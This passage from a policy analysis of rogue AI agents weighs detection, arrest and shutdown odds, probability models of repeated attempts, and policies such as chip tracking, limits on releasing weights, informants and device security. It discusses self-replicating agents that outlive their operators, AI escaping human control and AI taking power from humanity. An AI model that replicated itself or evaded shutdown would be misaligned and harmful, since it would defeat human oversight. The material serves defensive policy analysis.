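| Noticed soon after release | Uncertain: mistakes attract attention, but a quiet agent may not | Likely: theft and extortion produce complaints | Likely: employees and customers can recognise the agent | Unlikely: skilled operators can hide for months |
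| Author identified | Uncertain: no partners to inform, though some people brag | Uncertain: payments and messages leave a trail, but tracing it can take years | Likely: accounts and contracts lead to a legal name | Uncertain: rival governments investigate, but false clues can mislead them |
| Author arrested | Uncertain: easy once police have a name, unless the person is in a safe haven | Unlikely: leaders often live in safe havens | Unlikely: managers share responsibility, and intent is hard to prove | Unlikely: the state protects its own staff |
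| System disabled for good | Uncertain: possible on a few rented servers, but not once copies spread | Unlikely: partners and customers keep copies | Likely if the weights never left its servers, unlikely if it published them | Unlikely: the state can keep the weights and start again |

An arrest can prevent a second attack, but the first may already have done most of its harm. To stop a developer in time, someone with the power to act usually has to notice the project before the agent is released, or notice the agent soon afterwards.

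That power is weakest over the projects that are easiest to detect. An American regulator might know a company's address, electricity use and executives' names, and still have no authority to stop it from releasing a model. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that lawmakers were far from a consensus and that President Trump still opposed regulation. That month, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

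A House bill introduced after the Hugging Face break-in would require large developers to be able to shut their models down. Defying an emergency shutdown order would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*. But the bill would generally cover only systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, so it apparently would not cover a rogue company that had not yet sold anything. The European Commission can already restrict a model's sale, although the AI Act's research exemption may prevent it from acting before the model is on the market.

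The man in Manchester is in the opposite position. British police could arrest him before he launched anything, because his plan to break into banks is plainly criminal, but they don't know he exists. A company that knowingly ignores a danger may look just like a careless competitor until someone reads its internal messages.

A state laboratory can be hard to find and impossible to prosecute. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest probably have ordinary owners too, but roughly a million could be unaccounted for. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could hide the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under the sea, but only in demanding conditions. An underground site would be easier to maintain than an undersea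 one. A rival that found either kind of site could only negotiate, impose sanctions or attempt sabotage.

Dubber and Lazar think states have strong reasons to build autonomous cyber weapons. An agent that could disable another country's power or water would be useful for coercion, and a small state might see one that retaliates automatically as a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons. They expect competition to push states into using such agents before testing them properly. They doubt a ban would work, partly because a state can't show inspectors its secret attack methods without making those methods useless.

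### Why stopping most attempts may not be enough

If police stopped 90% of burglaries, it would be an extraordinary success, because the remaining burglaries would do roughly a tenth of the harm. The same rate could be a failure against developers who might each cause a catastrophe. If defenders stop each of *n* independent attempts with probability *p*, the chance that they stop all of them is:

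p^n

| Number of attempts | All stopped if p = 0.9 | All stopped if p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% |

If there were 20 attempts, defenders would need about a 99.5% chance of stopping each one to have a 90% chance of stopping them all, which is far higher than any success rate in the malware record.

The attempts might not be independent, however. Several developers might start with the same open-weight model and exploit the same weakness, so one patch could defeat them all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that defences are good and stop each attempt with probability 0.99, and a 50% chance that they are poor and stop each with probability 0.81. The average is still 0.9, but the chance of stopping all 20 rises from 12% to:

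0.5 × 0.99^20 + 0.5 × 0.81^20 ≈ 42%

The expected number of successful attempts is two in either case. Correlation makes it more likely that all 20 attempts are stopped, but it also makes failures cluster. If defences are poor, nearly four of the 20 attempts succeed on average, and responders may have to deal with several at once.

Many attempts would also fail harmlessly without anyone stopping them. ChaosGPT achieved nothing, and most of today's self-funding agents are fragile. If an attempt that defenders miss has only a probability *h* of causing a disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster altogether is:

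(1 − (1 − p) × h)^n

With p = 0.9, h = 0.05 and 20 attempts, this comes to about 90%, which is much less alarming than 12%. Defenders can also learn from failed attempts what to fix.

This is a good reason not to treat every rogue developer today as a potential catastrophe. But *h* is unlikely to stay at 5% if models keep improving. In Palisade's tests, agents became far better at copying themselves within a year. Cheaper models would also encourage more attempts. With 200 attempts instead of 20, and the same *p* and *h*, the chance of avoiding disaster falls to 37%, though nobody has a reliable estimate of any of these numbers.

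The calculation matters most for harm that society can't recover from. If one missed agent emptied some bank accounts and the banks could refund the money, the ordinary standard for crime would still be reasonable.

### Policies at each stage

Five kinds of policy could improve the odds, at different stages and against different developers:

| Policy | Stage it strengthens | Most useful against | Least useful against |
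|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on chips and cloud access | Noticing or blocking a project before release | Companies and state laboratories that train large models | Individuals who adapt public models |
| Limits on releasing weights | Keeping the starting material out of reach | Individuals and small criminal groups | State laboratories |
| Rewards and protection for informants | Noticing the project and identifying the author | Companies and criminal groups | Individuals who tell nobody |
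| Standing international teams | Identifying the author and disabling the system | Groups that rent servers in several countries | Developers in safe havens |
| Securing vulnerable devices | Slowing the spread after release | Replicators that break into computers | Agents that rent servers lawfully |

**Chips and cloud access.** A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so governments could in principle track each chip from the factory. But current export controls cannot by themselves verify who uses a chip or detect its diversion through another country, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *5G CATS* (2026) describes a California server dealer arrested in October 2026 over an alleged scheme to send more than $300 million of servers to China. In that case and an earlier one, investigators pieced together the shipments months or years later from payment and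 shipping records.

Chips that report their location could shorten this delay. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites Nvidia's work on a location-reporting tool and the Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed in March. Tracking adds costs for manufacturers and lawful buyers and can expose commercial secrets.

The main objection is that even very strict controls would miss small projects. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose banning anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. They would also require approval for training runs above 10^22 operations. The man in Manchester, with eight GPUs and a job of 1.8 × 10^20 operations, would be below both limits. To find him by monitoring hardware, a government would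 have to watch much smaller machines, perhaps including home computers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) expresses the hope that consumer computers could be exempt, but not if sufficiently advanced models have already spread. Governments that wait until then could therefore need far more surveillance.

**Releasing weights.** If nobody published a sufficiently capable model, the man in Manchester would have nothing to adapt. Commey's model helps show who would be affected. It assumes that people who are denied a model find a substitute at a constant rate λ per year, so the share still without one after *t* years is:

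e^(−λt)

In Commey's illustrative example, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year, 39% of these attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute, so withholding the model would hold back defenders more than the attackers it was meant to stop. Nearly all opportunistic attackers would still lack one, because they have almost no other way to get such a model. The numbers are assumptions, but the distinction between the two kinds of attacker matters because limits on release would do most against individuals, whom the police are least likely to find.

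Restricting open-weight models would harm open research, among other things. Tse and colleagues point out that some safety research requires direct access to a model's weights, and that outsiders can use published weights to check developers' claims. Open models also let hospitals and other organisations keep sensitive data on their own machines. Tse and colleagues argue that misuse of the largest models is mainly a risk from well-resourced groups, because such models are expensive to run and modify. Some of these researchers work for Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models, so they have a stake in the question, but the hardware requirements for Kimi K3 support their argument.

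Developers elsewhere can publish a similar model a few months later, which is a harder problem for any one country to solve. One compromise is to give selected defenders a model first and publish it later. Commey shows that this gives defenders a real head start only if they deploy their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Finding weaknesses quickly therefore doesn't help if the patches take a year to reach users.

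**Informants.** Microsoft's $250,000 reward helped catch the author of the Sasser worm within a week, and a defector exposed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates spies, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible ways to look for secret projects, and estimates that they will be ready in less than a year. Rewards cost little compared with tracking every chip. But they can attract false accusations, and Microsoft has announced no payment for its other reward offers for naming malware authors.

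More aggressive versions would treat researchers as suspects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists lie detectors, sting operations and intelligence gathering on people who seem likely to join a banned project, as well as anonymous reporting channels. If a screening method wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 honest researchers, investigators would have 1,000 innocent people to question. Such methods could also discourage legitimate safety research on replicators, because that research can look a lot like the banned work.

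**International teams.** One government's request to another for evidence can take longer than a replicator's entire outbreak. A permanent team of police, prosecutors and technical staff from several countries could agree in advance on whom to call at each cloud company and what evidence a court would need. Operation Endgame shows that countries can coordinate large takedowns, although it works on targets that investigators have studied for months. The team would be fairly cheap, but the countries would have to pay specialists to prepare for an emergency that might never happen.

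These teams would also need to plan for the harm their own actions could cause. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) warns that containing an AI could mean restricting or shutting down critical infrastructure, and recommends preparing society for that harm as well. Safe havens would probably not cooperate. There is also a civil-liberties objection, because a team that can disconnect customers or run software on private computers within hours could misuse that power. Requiring a judge's approval would reduce this risk but take time.

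**Vulnerable devices.** Computers can be secured without knowing who the rogue developer is, and securing them also protects against ordinary criminals. The Dutch trial against Mirai showed that internet providers can get infected devices cleaned quickly by quarantining customers. Dubber and Lazar recommend dividing infrastructure networks into separate sections, so that an agent in a water plant's systems can't reach the power grid, and keeping manual controls that work without computers. The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would help businesses and federal agencies detect dangerous agents on their own networks (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026).

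The cost of better security is spread over millions of owners, many of whom have little reason to pay it. For years, security experts have recommended separate networks and backup systems, but Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that many operators still haven't adopted them. Better security also doesn't stop an agent that pays for its own servers and helps someone commit a crime offline.

### Prevention or resilience?

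Researchers disagree about whether to focus on preventing dangerous AI or on preparing society to withstand it. Scher and colleagues favor prevention because they think that AI much smarter than people could permanently take power from humanity, and that developers are not on track to make such systems safe. If AI did take power, nobody could arrest the developer or learn from the first failure. They therefore want the United States and China to lead an international halt to frontier AI development, and to restrict some research as well as large training runs.

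Scher and colleagues accept that this would sacrifice useful technology, create some risk of authoritarian control and leak sensitive information to inspectors. They also say that the political will for it doesn't exist. If the United States halted alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. Anthropic has called for a slowdown that developers can verify, but Goldstein reports that it has also pointed out that each developer has an enormous incentive to continue in secret, because whoever does so while the others pause could take the lead.

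Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, favour resilience over trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that such attempts depend on a single barrier, which one technical advance could break. Nuclear controls work partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent. They expect controls on AI to delay its spread by a few months at most. For a longer delay, governments would have to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps decide what researchers may publish.

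Kapoor and Narayanan give the early internet as an example of the alternative. Software companies defeated worms by improving their products, issuing patches faster and paying people who reported weaknesses, without governments restricting access to computers. They admit that the transition was painful, and that resilience needs funding and coordination that the US government has been bad at providing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested.

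The history of worms supports them only up to a point. Patching ended many outbreaks, but Conficker was still on nearly a million machines after six years. That was tolerable because its operators had abandoned it, whereas an autonomous agent on that many machines could still act without its operators.

Toner takes a position between the two. She thinks that trying to keep a fixed capability, such as hacking a power grid, from criminals indefinitely would become more intrusive and less effective every year, because the capability keeps getting cheaper. But she supports delaying its spread to create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what is coming and can prepare. She says her argument doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control, and that very fast progress could leave too little time to adapt.

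In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also present adaptation as a complement to restrictions. They argue that restrictions become less feasible as the number of advanced developers grows, and block beneficial uses along with harmful ones. Hanson (2018) is more sceptical of prevention in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. He doubts that technology is generally making it easier for small groups to cause mass destruction, and warns against relying too heavily on stronger governance.

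Much of the disagreement depends on whether society could survive the first serious failure. If it could, resilience has the advantage of working against undetected developers, and defenders would learn from each attack what to improve. If the first failure could be irreversible, the repeated-attempts calculation favours prevention, even if it requires large sacrifices. The argument for prevention is strongest for frontier training, which few organisations can do and outsiders can often detect. It is much weaker for the man in Manchester, because the model he wants to adapt is already public.

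Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time, but that time may be short. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, a cloud company might have time to patch its servers before a new hacking ability becomes widely available. A water utility that needs to replace its control system, or a family with an old TV box, almost certainly would not.
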